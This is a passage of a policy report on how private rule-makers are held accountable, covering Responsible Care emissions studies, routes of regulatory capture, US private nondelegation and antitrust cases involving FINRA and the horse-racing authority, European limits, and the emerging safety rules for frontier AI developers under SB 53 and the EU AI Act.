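King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which all but the smaller plants must report their emissions. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year and branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, and scored every plant by how far it was above or below that level. They then averaged the scores for each company and tested whether members of the program improved faster than non-members.

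Members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, with non-members speeding up after 1990 while members continued at about their old pace. Members were also larger, better known and more polluting than comparable companies to begin with. When King and Lenox used a method that removes lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about saying that the program did harm, but more confident that it had not helped.

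Simply comparing members with non-members can mislead, because companies that expect trouble reducing pollution may be more likely to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by looking at conditions at a company's other plants. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join the program, but it would not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana pollute more when pressure elsewhere leads their owner to join, membership is the likely cause.

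Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that, across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress. The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not spread to Louisiana. Such spread would probably make membership look better than it was, so it does not account for the increase.

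Membership seems to have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce routine emissions. Estimates for the same years range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the method. This difference makes sense if companies mostly respond to their own losses, since an explosion damages the company's plant while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbors.

The association began requiring certification by outside auditors in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. These results do not prove that certification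 had no effect, but they are disappointing for a reform that many critics of the program had wanted. One possible explanation is that auditors were certifying procedures, and a company can have an excellent waste-reduction program on paper and still produce a lot of waste.

### When the threat of a law makes a code work

Andrew King was one of the two researchers who first evaluated Responsible Care. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he later said that effective industry codes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, and have forums where members can revise the rules.

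There is some evidence that the threat of regulation helps keep firms accountable, though mostly firms that were already behaving well. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examined an Environmental Protection Agency policy that reduces penalties for companies that monitor themselves and report their own violations. Facilities that signed up had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution afterwards, but the improvement was clear only among those with clean records. Regulators seem to have understood this, because they inspected the clean facilities less often and did not significantly relax their scrutiny of the others. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that facilities with poor records were less likely to follow through on promises to regulate themselves, and concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement that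 deters by punishing.

The threat of government regulation can also disappear after even a weak response from industry. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) describes simulations based on people's support for stricter government rules. The side that wanted stricter rules prevailed in 68 percent of cases when there was no self-regulation, 16 percent when many companies adopted a weak code, and 4 percent when many adopted a demanding one. A demanding code made little difference if only a few companies adopted it. An industry that mainly wants to avoid a law therefore has more reason to get many companies to adopt its code than to make the code strict.

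Public health has many examples of weak codes. *Legal and regulatory instruments for NCD prevention*, a 2024 review of measures against conditions such as heart disease and cancer in wealthy countries, found that evaluations almost always reported self-regulation to be ineffective. Britain's Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which food and alcohol companies made voluntary pledges, followed the same pattern. An evaluation, *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, notes that such agreements usually have vague commitments and little monitoring. It adds that British retailers and manufacturers had asked the government for stronger measures, so that competitors could not gain by doing less. Governments may choose voluntary codes mainly where a law would be hard to pass, so any policy would probably have struggled in these cases.

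Monitoring keeps the threat of government intervention credible. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"*, a study of salt-reduction programs in Australia and Britain, argues that independent monitoring gives a government the evidence it needs to justify stepping in when a voluntary program is too slow. Without such monitoring, the government has to take the industry's word for the results, and van Koten's model predicts failure in that situation.

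### The cases side by side

The table compares six of the bodies from the earlier sections. It leaves out Boeing's unit and the credit rating agencies because they judge individual aircraft and bonds instead of writing rules for an industry, though both are useful evidence about enforcement and funding.

| Feature | FINRA | FASB | IASB | INPO | ICANN | NERC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government approves each rule | Mostly | No | In the EU | No | No | Yes |
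| Government can change a rule | Yes | Yes | Adopters can omit parts | No | No | It can order a new draft |
| Board majority from outside the industry | Yes, though FINRA wants to end it | Yes | Yes | No | Mixed | Yes |
| Compulsory funding | Yes | Yes | No | No, membership dues | Through contracts | Yes |
| Separate body enforces | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Open records | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | No | Partly | Partly |
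| Outside appeal | SEC, then courts | No | No | No | Arbitrators | FERC, then courts |
| Shared fate among firms | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | Some | Some |
| State has used its backstop | 1996 | 1978 | 2004 | 1987, against a member | 2012 and 2020 | 2010 |

The evidence is broadest for a public backstop that the state has actually used. The NASD changed its board and its disciplinary process after the SEC's 1996 settlement. NERC let its board bypass a failed industry vote after FERC's order in 2010. Philadelphia Electric replaced its leaders after the NRC shut Peach Bottom, and ICANN accepted stricter terms on conflicts of interest after the Commerce Department rejected its bid in 2012. Each case also involved other pressures, so none is conclusive alone, but the pattern appears in four industries.

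A government's power to overrule a private rule-maker makes that body answerable to the government of the day, but it protects the public only if the government wants to use it that way. In 1978 the SEC used its power over FASB to relieve oil companies of a strict accounting standard, and the EU used its power over the IASB to help banks.

Several cases also suggest that inspectors should not depend on the firms they inspect. Market makers influenced the NASD's discipline, a rival audit firm approved Arthur Andersen's quality controls shortly after Enron's bankruptcy, and Boeing employees acting for the FAA apparently did not tell it about a dangerous simulator test. Members of Responsible Care graded themselves and polluted no less. INPO is the exception, since it borrows many of its staff from the industry. But its borrowed evaluators have a reason to be strict, because an accident at the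 plant they are reviewing could close their own. Boeing engineers checking Boeing aircraft had no comparable reason.

Open records matter mostly because they let outsiders find what the official supervisor missed. Academics used price data to expose the Nasdaq convention, and others used FINRA's public database to study repeat offenders. King and Lenox relied on the unusually detailed public reports that the United States requires on toxic chemicals, and observed that their study would have been almost impossible in many other industries.

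INPO does not fit this pattern, since it seems to have improved safety despite its secrecy, though Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse are evidence against that. Openness can also achieve little by itself. ICANN published thousands of comments against lifting the .org price caps, then lifted the caps. But the published record helped the arbitrators who later ruled that ICANN had broken its bylaws.

The evidence that government approval of each rule keeps private rule-makers accountable is weaker than one might expect. FERC used its approval power well when it demanded improvements to most of NERC's first binding standards. But approval did not address the NASD's main problem, which was failing to enforce sound rules it already had. Approval also does not help when nobody has proposed a rule, and binding winter standards for power plants did not take effect until twelve years after the cold spell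 of 2011.

The supervising agency may also lack the staff to review everything properly. Burton (2024), a Heritage Foundation scholar, told Congress that the SEC's oversight of SROs was inadequate and that the SROs' combined staff and budgets were comparable to the SEC's. Heritage wants to abolish FINRA, but the size of the SROs is a matter of record.

A regulator that can write or order rules can fill gaps left by the power to approve them. The SEC did this with its Order Handling Rules after the Nasdaq scandal, and in 2024 NERC's board adopted a standard over the industry's objections because FERC had ordered one. The 1978 decision on oil companies is a counterexample, so two cases support this power and one counts against it.

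An outside majority on the board is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Utility executives fill INPO's board, yet INPO was strict with Peach Bottom. FASB's members give up their outside jobs, but they still weakened the rules on bank losses within three weeks of a hostile hearing. Independent members seem to help when the industry opposes a particular rule, as in NERC's 2024 vote and FASB's original proposal on stock options. The 1996 changes at the NASD are harder to interpret because the new board members arrived together with new trading rules and more money for surveillance.

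Compulsory funding prevents an industry from withholding money from its overseer. The auditors' professional body did this in 2000, when it refused to pay for reviews it disliked, but no audit firm can do it to the PCAOB. The IASB still relies partly on contributions and has trouble collecting them. INPO is again an exception, because no law requires its dues and yet no operator has left. Insurance and the NRC make leaving difficult, so these dues are not entirely voluntary.

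Outside appeals mainly protect the regulated firms at both NERC and FINRA. ICANN's arbitration comes closest to an exception, since the arbitrators ruled for Namecheap, a customer of the registries, but the price caps did not return. Appeals are valuable for fairness and may stop large firms from using a private body against small ones, but none of the cases shows an appeal correcting lax enforcement.

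Of these features, a shared fate among firms has the most famous example, INPO, but the least support from other cases. INPO is the only body here whose members could all lose their business because of one member's mistake. After Bhopal, the chemical companies also believed they shared a reputation, yet Responsible Care did not make its members cleaner. King and Lenox suggested that a trade association can protect a reputation by influencing public perceptions without fixing the underlying problem. They also pointed out that INPO, unlike the chemical association, could rely on the NRC to punish offenders. INPO's success therefore does not show what a shared fate would achieve without a strong public regulator.

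### Four routes of capture

Regulated firms have influenced private rule-makers through the board and its committees, funding, staff, and legislators. The evidence is much better for some of these routes than for others, and few of the episodes fully meet Carpenter and Moss's strict test for capture.

In the Nasdaq scandal, the best-documented case, capture happened through the board and its committees. The SEC had tapes and internal documents, so the evidence of intent is much better than usual, but it covers only one body in one decade. Utilities also voted down part of the grid standard that FERC had asked for, but they did so openly and FERC could respond. A captured committee is more dangerous when its decisions are confidential, as disciplinary decisions often are until the case is over.

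Funding has caused trouble in more industries than any other route to capture. For example, Enron asked about donating to the international accounting board. But credit ratings are the only case in which researchers have measured the effect of funding using a reasonable comparison. Ratings rose once the sellers of bonds were paying for them.

Changing who pays does not always solve the problem, since the private ratings that life insurers pay for also look inflated. Governments can also apply financial pressure, as the SEC did when it linked the IASB's funding to foreign companies' right to use IASB standards. Whether that counts as capture depends on whose interests the government is serving.

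People who work for a private rule-maker may trade favors for a job. A PCAOB employee leaked inspection lists to KPMG in the hope of getting a job in return. ICANN's chairman raised a similar suspicion when he joined a company that stood to gain from ICANN's vote on new domains. There is clear evidence of intent in the KPMG case, but the leak broke the secrecy of inspections and did not change any rule. In the ICANN case, nobody has shown that the prospect of a job changed the vote.

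Other staff bring the industry's assumptions without having made any deal with it, as FASB members from financial services did with fair-value accounting. Banks later fought fair-value methods, so this influence does not always help the firms. INPO relies heavily on people from the nuclear industry and has mostly benefited from their knowledge.

Private bodies have the most difficulty preventing companies from influencing their rules through legislators, because a private body's authority usually depends on the legislature's tolerance. Technology companies put pressure on FASB this way in 1994, as did American banks in 2009. In Europe, banks went through governments and the European Commission to change the IASB's rules in 2008. Ramanna's work on goodwill provides the most specific evidence of this kind of influence.

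All these episodes come from accounting, so they support confident conclusions about accounting boards but only tentative ones about other bodies. Still, firms probably turn to legislators when a board will not give them what they want. The NASD's market makers had little need to lobby Congress while they had influence over the NASD's committees. If this pattern holds, making a board more independent will tend to move the lobbying to the legislature, where companies have an advantage on technical questions that few voters follow. The scandals that preceded FASB's 2004 standard on stock options probably reduced that advantage for a while.

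## How much rule-making may the law let private bodies do?

In the United States, a constitutional rule called the private nondelegation doctrine allows a private body to exercise regulatory power only under the control of government officials. The doctrine applies when Congress or an agency gives a private body power over others, as Congress did with NERC. It does not cover INPO's plant evaluations, because no law makes utilities submit to them.

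### Two coal cases and a telephone fund

Under a 1935 law, if the producers of more than two-thirds of the coal agreed on wages and hours with representatives of most miners, those terms bound every coal producer. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the law gave private producers power over small competitors whose interests might conflict with their own.

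Congress rewrote the law so that boards of producers could only propose minimum prices. A federal commission could approve, reject or change the proposals. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld the new law because the boards were subordinate to the commission, which set the prices.

The Court returned to the subject in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidizes service for people who would otherwise struggle to get it. A private nonprofit runs the fund for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and supplies the projections used to calculate each company's bill. If the fund needs $2 billion for a quarter and the companies expect $6 billion of the relevant revenue, each company owes a third of its share of that revenue.

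Challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamped the nonprofit's figures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the Court answered that a private body may make recommendations as long as they cannot take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". The FCC also appointed the nonprofit's board, approved its budget and could revise its projections.

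This test depends on who makes the final decision, and it requires little evidence that officials think hard before making it. FINRA's day-trading rule passes easily because the SEC approved it before it took effect. FINRA's fee changes are less certain to pass, since most take effect before the SEC has acted on them. Letting a proposal count as approved when the agency misses a deadline is probably safe, because the Court upheld the FCC's system even though FCC rules treated the nonprofit's projections as approved if the agency didn't act within 14 days.

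FASB looks more exposed because the SEC recognized the board in advance, so each new accounting standard binds listed companies without a separate SEC decision. The best defense is that the SEC kept its power to write accounting rules and has used it to overrule FASB. But *Consumers' Research* may not extend to FASB, because the Court was judging a body that did arithmetic and FASB makes policy.

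### The horse-racing cases

In 2020 Congress gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. Five of the Authority's governors come from outside the industry and four from inside it. Congress copied much of the design from the SEC's supervision of FINRA, but chose the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which mainly handles competition and consumer protection, to supervise the Authority.

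At first the FTC had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to the Authority's horseshoe rule, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's views. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down this arrangement in November 2022. Within weeks Congress let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, in nearly the same words that give the SEC power over FINRA's rules. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits now agree that this change made the rule-making constitutional.

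They disagree about enforcement. The Authority and its contractors can investigate, issue subpoenas, search premises and impose fines and bans. The Authority can also ask a court for an injunction. Anyone it punishes can get a fresh hearing from an FTC judge and then ask the FTC to review the result. The penalty applies in the meantime unless the judge or the FTC suspends it.

The Sixth Circuit upheld these powers for the second time on December 17, 2025. The challengers brought a "facial" challenge to the whole statute, so they had to show that no application of it could be valid. The court held that the FTC keeps ultimate authority because it controls the rules for searches and hearings and can reconsider every penalty. The FTC could also require the Authority to seek permission before bringing a case. The court left harder questions for a dispute over an actual enforcement action.

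*Brief for the Federal Respondents*, by Justice Department lawyers Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, defends this reasoning with an example. The Authority limits how often a jockey may strike a horse during a race. If it punishes a jockey after watching a video, the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself, so the Authority has in effect only made a recommendation.

On June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the Authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional. Duncan (2026) wrote for the court that investigating, punishing and suing are executive functions, which a private body may perform only under an agency's control. He argued that the FTC's review comes too late, because by then the Authority may have searched someone's property and fined them, and a person who settles may never get a review.

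Duncan described a veterinarian who had left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer, where the Authority's investigators found them two weeks after the ban began. He had bought the substance long before and had not tried to use it on a horse, but he received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. An FTC judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to hear a further appeal. The Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings by June 2026.

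Duncan also rejected the Sixth Circuit's argument that the FTC could require the Authority to seek permission. He reasoned that Congress had assigned enforcement to the Authority, and that an agency cannot rewrite a statute by issuing a rule. He added that the FTC has no role before or after the Authority seeks an injunction.

The jockey example shows that some enforcement leaves the FTC a real decision, which helps the government against a facial challenge. But the example works because the evidence is on film, and nobody can undo a search by reviewing it later. The injunctions are the hardest part of the statute to defend. In the other cases, courts differ mainly over whether a supervisory power counts if the agency has not used it. The Nasdaq scandal is a reason to be wary of relying on unused powers.

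But the doctrine would not have helped in the Nasdaq scandal. The people who bring these cases are nearly always the targets of private power, such as horse owners and brokers. Someone harmed by a private body's failure to investigate has little to challenge, because the body has not used its power. The doctrine therefore protects much better against overly harsh private enforcers than against captured, lenient ones.

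### What the Supreme Court has done so far

Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* reports that in October 2024 the Supreme Court suspended a Fifth Circuit ruling against the Authority's enforcement, so the Authority could keep working. On June 30, 2025, the Court set that ruling aside and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider it in light of *Consumers' Research*, according to the Supreme Court's docket in *No. 24-489* (2024). It did the same with the Sixth Circuit's decision. Each court then reached the same result as before.

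Oklahoma and its allies asked the Court on May 15, 2026, to review the Sixth Circuit's second ruling. The docket for their petition, No. 25-1325, shows that the Court twice gave the other side more time to respond (Supreme Court, *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al*, 2026). In August the government and the Authority filed their own petitions for review of the Fifth Circuit's decision. Sauer and Shumate's brief urged the Court to hear those cases and leave No. 25-1325 undecided until it had ruled on them.

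All these petitions were still pending on September 8, according to the Congressional Research Service. That month Supreme Court Report, a website that forecasts cases from docket data, estimated a 62 percent chance that the Court would hear the government's case. Its base rate for comparable petitions was about 4 percent. The Court is more likely to hear a case when appeals courts directly conflict or when the government asks for review.

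### FINRA's expulsions and the Appointments Clause

FINRA has faced a similar challenge. It accused the brokerage Alpine Securities of charging customers excessive fees, and a FINRA panel ordered the firm's expulsion. While Alpine appealed within FINRA, FINRA accused it of violating an order to stop and began a faster proceeding to expel it. Alpine sued, arguing that a private body could not have this power.

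In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (November 2024), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Alpine on one point, holding that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision on its merits. Because federal law requires brokers to belong to FINRA, an expelled firm could go out of business while its appeal was pending. The SEC could choose to suspend the expulsion, but the court did not think this was enough.

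The decision was a narrow, preliminary ruling about expulsion, and the court let FINRA's proceeding against Alpine continue. The ruling also changed little for FINRA, since its rules already delayed fines and suspensions during an appeal to the SEC. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the proceeding against Alpine because he thought FINRA was probably exercising executive power without enough supervision. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

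Duncan also distinguished FINRA from the Authority. The SEC can investigate brokers itself, enforce FINRA's rules, remove FINRA's directors or cancel its registration, and the FTC has no such powers over the Authority. But he expressly gave no opinion on whether FINRA's own enforcement is constitutional. He noted that most of the older decisions in FINRA's favor concerned the SEC's control over rules and did not consider a challenge to executive power.

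Opponents of private regulators have a second argument, based on the Constitution's Appointments Clause. The clause requires people who hold continuing federal offices and exercise significant authority to be appointed by the president, usually with the Senate's consent, or in some cases by a court or the head of a department. *Kielczewski v. SEC* raises the argument against FINRA. Gulf Coast Racing, a Texas racetrack, has made it against the Authority and asked the Supreme Court to consider it. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, agreed that Congress had given the Authority government power and that its directors therefore need the same kind of appointment as federal officers.

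The usual reply is that the clause covers only the government. In *Lebron* (1995), the Court treated the passenger railroad Amtrak as part of the government for free-speech purposes because Congress had created it to serve government objectives and the government kept permanent authority to appoint most of its board. The Fifth Circuit applied this test to the Authority and found it private. The argument that FINRA is private is even stronger, since it grew out of a dealers' association and no official appoints its governors. In a 2010 case about the PCAOB, whose members the SEC appoints, the Supreme Court contrasted that board with private self-regulatory organizations.

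Gulf Coast objects that the Authority's founders incorporated it in Delaware only weeks before Congress gave it power. If a private charter is enough to avoid the clause, Congress could give power over federal law to people whom no elected official chose. This worry is reasonable, but accepting the argument would also mean that FINRA's members could no longer elect governors. The president or the SEC would choose the people who discipline brokers, which would reduce the industry's influence and increase the White House's.

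### When the president controls the supervisor

The agencies that supervise private rule-makers have often been independent. Since 1935 the Supreme Court had let Congress bar presidents from dismissing FTC commissioners except for misconduct or poor performance. President Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 without citing either reason. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Court ruled against such protections for the heads of independent agencies. The decision left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*.

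The reasoning probably extends to FERC and the NRC, whose members have similar protection by statute. The Exchange Act doesn't expressly protect SEC commissioners, though courts had long assumed they were protected too.

This change mostly helps private bodies under the private nondelegation doctrine. The doctrine exists to keep regulatory power with people who answer to voters, and FINRA now answers more directly, through the SEC, to an elected president. The change also makes public oversight depend more on the president's priorities. A president could use the agency that approves an industry's rules to seek leniency for that industry or to punish a company. The SEC's 1978 decision in favor of the oil companies is a precedent for leniency.

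The president cannot fire a private body's governors at will, so Congress may be tempted to use such bodies to preserve some independence from presidential control. Judges who favor that control would have good reason to be suspicious of the plan.

*Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality* (Somin, 2026) raises the possibility that the ruling makes some agencies illegal altogether, if Congress intended them to exist only as independent bodies. This seems unlikely, because courts usually remove an invalid clause and keep the rest of a law. But a private rule-maker that lost its supervising agency would also lose its main defense against a nondelegation challenge.

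### Why competitors need permission to agree

A private body that operates without government power avoids these constitutional limits, but antitrust law still applies to its members. The Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a safety motive does not excuse them. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978 because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful, and Congress had decided otherwise.

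Courts are more tolerant of technical standards, but companies can abuse those too. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the private association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting. The association rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. State and local governments routinely adopted the code as law, but the Supreme Court held that this did not protect the steel makers from an antitrust suit.

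Supervision by a government agency can provide that protection. The Supreme Court explained when in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the dispute over the Dallas dealer's private wires. Among ordinary businesses, cutting off the dealer would have been an illegal boycott. The Court said the Exchange Act excused such conduct only as far as was necessary for self-regulation, and the exchange had given the dealer no explanation or hearing. The Court also counted it against the exchange that the SEC could not review the decision. In 1975 the Court held that even fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law, because the SEC had authority over them and had been using it.

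*Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) extended the protection. Investors had accused ten leading investment banks of jointly forcing buyers of popular new shares to pay inflated commissions or to promise to buy more shares later at higher prices. The Court blocked the antitrust suit, even on the assumption that securities law also prohibited what the banks had done. It considered the following:

- whether securities regulators had authority over the conduct;
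- whether they were using that authority;
- whether applying both sets of laws could produce conflicting requirements;
- whether the conduct was central to the securities markets.

The second consideration makes immunity harder to get than approval under the say-so test. In 2015, the Supreme Court set a similarly demanding standard for state licensing boards. Dentists controlled North Carolina's dental board, which had ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Court denied the board immunity because no state official had actively supervised it. A supervisor must actually review the substance of such a decision and be able to veto or change it. An agency that approves everything without reading it might therefore satisfy the Constitution but leave companies open to antitrust suits.

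Immunity from antitrust suits has a downside for the public. Such suits helped end the Nasdaq pricing convention, but if investors brought a similar class action today, market makers could invoke *Credit Suisse* to claim immunity.

AI companies have asked Washington for more safety regulation and for antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to AI development. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted their sincerity in September. Companies do sometimes use safety as cover, as the steel makers did. But the AI companies also have a legitimate reason to ask for exemptions, because an agreement to slow development restricts competition and the engineers' case suggests that good intentions would not protect them.

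### The European limits

European law has its own version of the doctrine, which dates from a 1958 case about scrap metal. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steel companies a levy to make imported scrap cheaper. The Italian steelmaker Meroni challenged its bill and won. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it could strictly review, not broad discretion to make economic policy.

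The court has since relaxed these limits for the EU's own agencies. In 2014 it let the EU's securities agency keep an emergency power to ban short selling, which is a bet that a share price will fall. The law set precise conditions for using the power, and courts could review the agency's decisions.

Private bodies in Europe have more influence through harmonised standards. The European Commission asks a body such as the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), a private association of national standards organizations, to write detailed technical requirements. Once the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that products that meet the standard also meet the law. This is a form of recognition, and companies can in principle prove compliance another way.

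In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a dispute over faulty stone beneath a Dublin youth center, the Court of Justice held that such a standard forms part of EU law, so the court could interpret it. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), two nonprofits wanted free copies of toy safety standards, which standards organizations normally sell. The court annulled the Commission's refusal to release them because people must be able to know the law. These rulings make private standards easier for the public to examine and for courts to interpret, but they leave open how far the *Meroni* limits apply to the organizations that write them. The rulings could also reduce those organizations' income from sales.

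### What control each function needs

The table applies to private bodies in the United States whose decisions legally bind companies. For inspections and fines, it lists both the control that the Sixth Circuit accepted and the stricter control that would probably satisfy the Fifth Circuit.

| Function | Public control needed | How settled is the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | An official makes the decision | Settled since 1940 |
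| Write rules | An agency approves each rule before it takes effect, and can reject or change it on policy grounds | Mostly settled; less clear for rules that take effect on filing and for advance recognition |
| Inspect | Sixth Circuit: an agency controls the rules for searches and subpoenas. Fifth Circuit: it must also control the investigations | Courts disagree |
| Fine | Sixth Circuit: an agency can rehear the case afterwards. Fifth Circuit: it must control enforcement from the start | Courts disagree |
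| Expel from a compulsory body | An agency reviews the decision on its merits before the expulsion takes effect | One preliminary appeals court ruling, *Alpine* |

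## Who writes the safety rules for frontier AI now, and what has been proposed?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, write most of their own safety rules. No private body has the kind of legal power over them that FINRA has over brokers. California and the European Union require developers to follow safety rules, and in 2026 several people, including a member of the US cabinet, drew up plans for a supervised private regulator. In September, the White House and six companies signed a voluntary accord instead.

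### What developers promise, and what California makes them keep

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. A framework typically names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company will put in place before releasing a model with those abilities. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tightened security and added filters because it could not rule out that the model had one of these abilities.

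A company can drop a voluntary promise when its competitors do not make the same one. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up a central safety guarantee because it saw little sense in making such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI had already cut the time it spent testing models before release.

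California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns the frameworks into legal duties. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A common way to estimate this figure is to multiply the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens (fragments of text) it trains on, and by six. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would just pass the threshold, because 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ is about 1.02 × 10²⁶.

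Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework, and describe how it takes account of national and international standards and industry best practices. They must also report serious safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

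SB 53 sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have required yearly outside audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that across states the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law.

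### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing to an industry association for AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the nonprofit in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. According to Thomas, every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it in April 2026. Its members fund it, share information about threats and publish guidance on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities.

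As with INPO, the government has not given the Forum any power, but the Forum does not grade its members, and a developer can ignore its guidance or leave. The Forum has some indirect influence in California because SB 53 refers to industry best practices, and the Forum is an obvious source of them.

### Europe's code of practice and its unfinished standards

The European Union's AI Act directly imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

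The act states these duties in general terms, and a code of practice supplies the detail. The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups took part. The code appeared in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, assess each model for risks including cyberattacks and loss of human control, and send the AI Office a report when they release the model. In many cases they must also bring in independent evaluators.

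Signing is voluntary. The Commission has found the code adequate, so developers can use it to show that they comply with the act. Those that refuse to sign must show compliance another way. This is recognition in the same sense as for FASB. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. From August 2026, the Commission is due to have the power under the act to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the drafters had failed to produce an adequate code in time, the Commission could have written common rules itself.

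Private bodies have a larger role in rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, its sister organization for electrical standards, to write harmonised standards for these uses. Thomas describes such bodies as composed mostly of industry participants. The joint committee of CEN and CENELEC missed its original April 2025 deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed postponing the high-risk rules. A harmonised standard for the most capable models could eventually replace the code of practice as the usual way to show compliance.

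| Rules | Who writes them? | Who must approve them? | Who pays? | Who enforces them and hears appeals? | Who can take the power back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' frameworks under SB 53 | Each developer | No one outside the company | Each developer | California's attorney general, through the courts | California's legislature, or Congress by overriding state law |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Its staff and members' experts | No government agency | Member companies | Nobody | No state gave it any |
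| EU code of practice | Independent experts, with public input | The Commission assesses whether it is adequate | Mainly the EU | The Commission enforces the act; appeals go to the EU courts | The Commission |
| European harmonised standards | Committees of CEN and CENELEC | The Commission, before it publishes the reference | Participants, buyers of standards and public grants | National authorities and courts | The Commission, which can write its own specifications |

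### Washington's reviews in the summer of 2026

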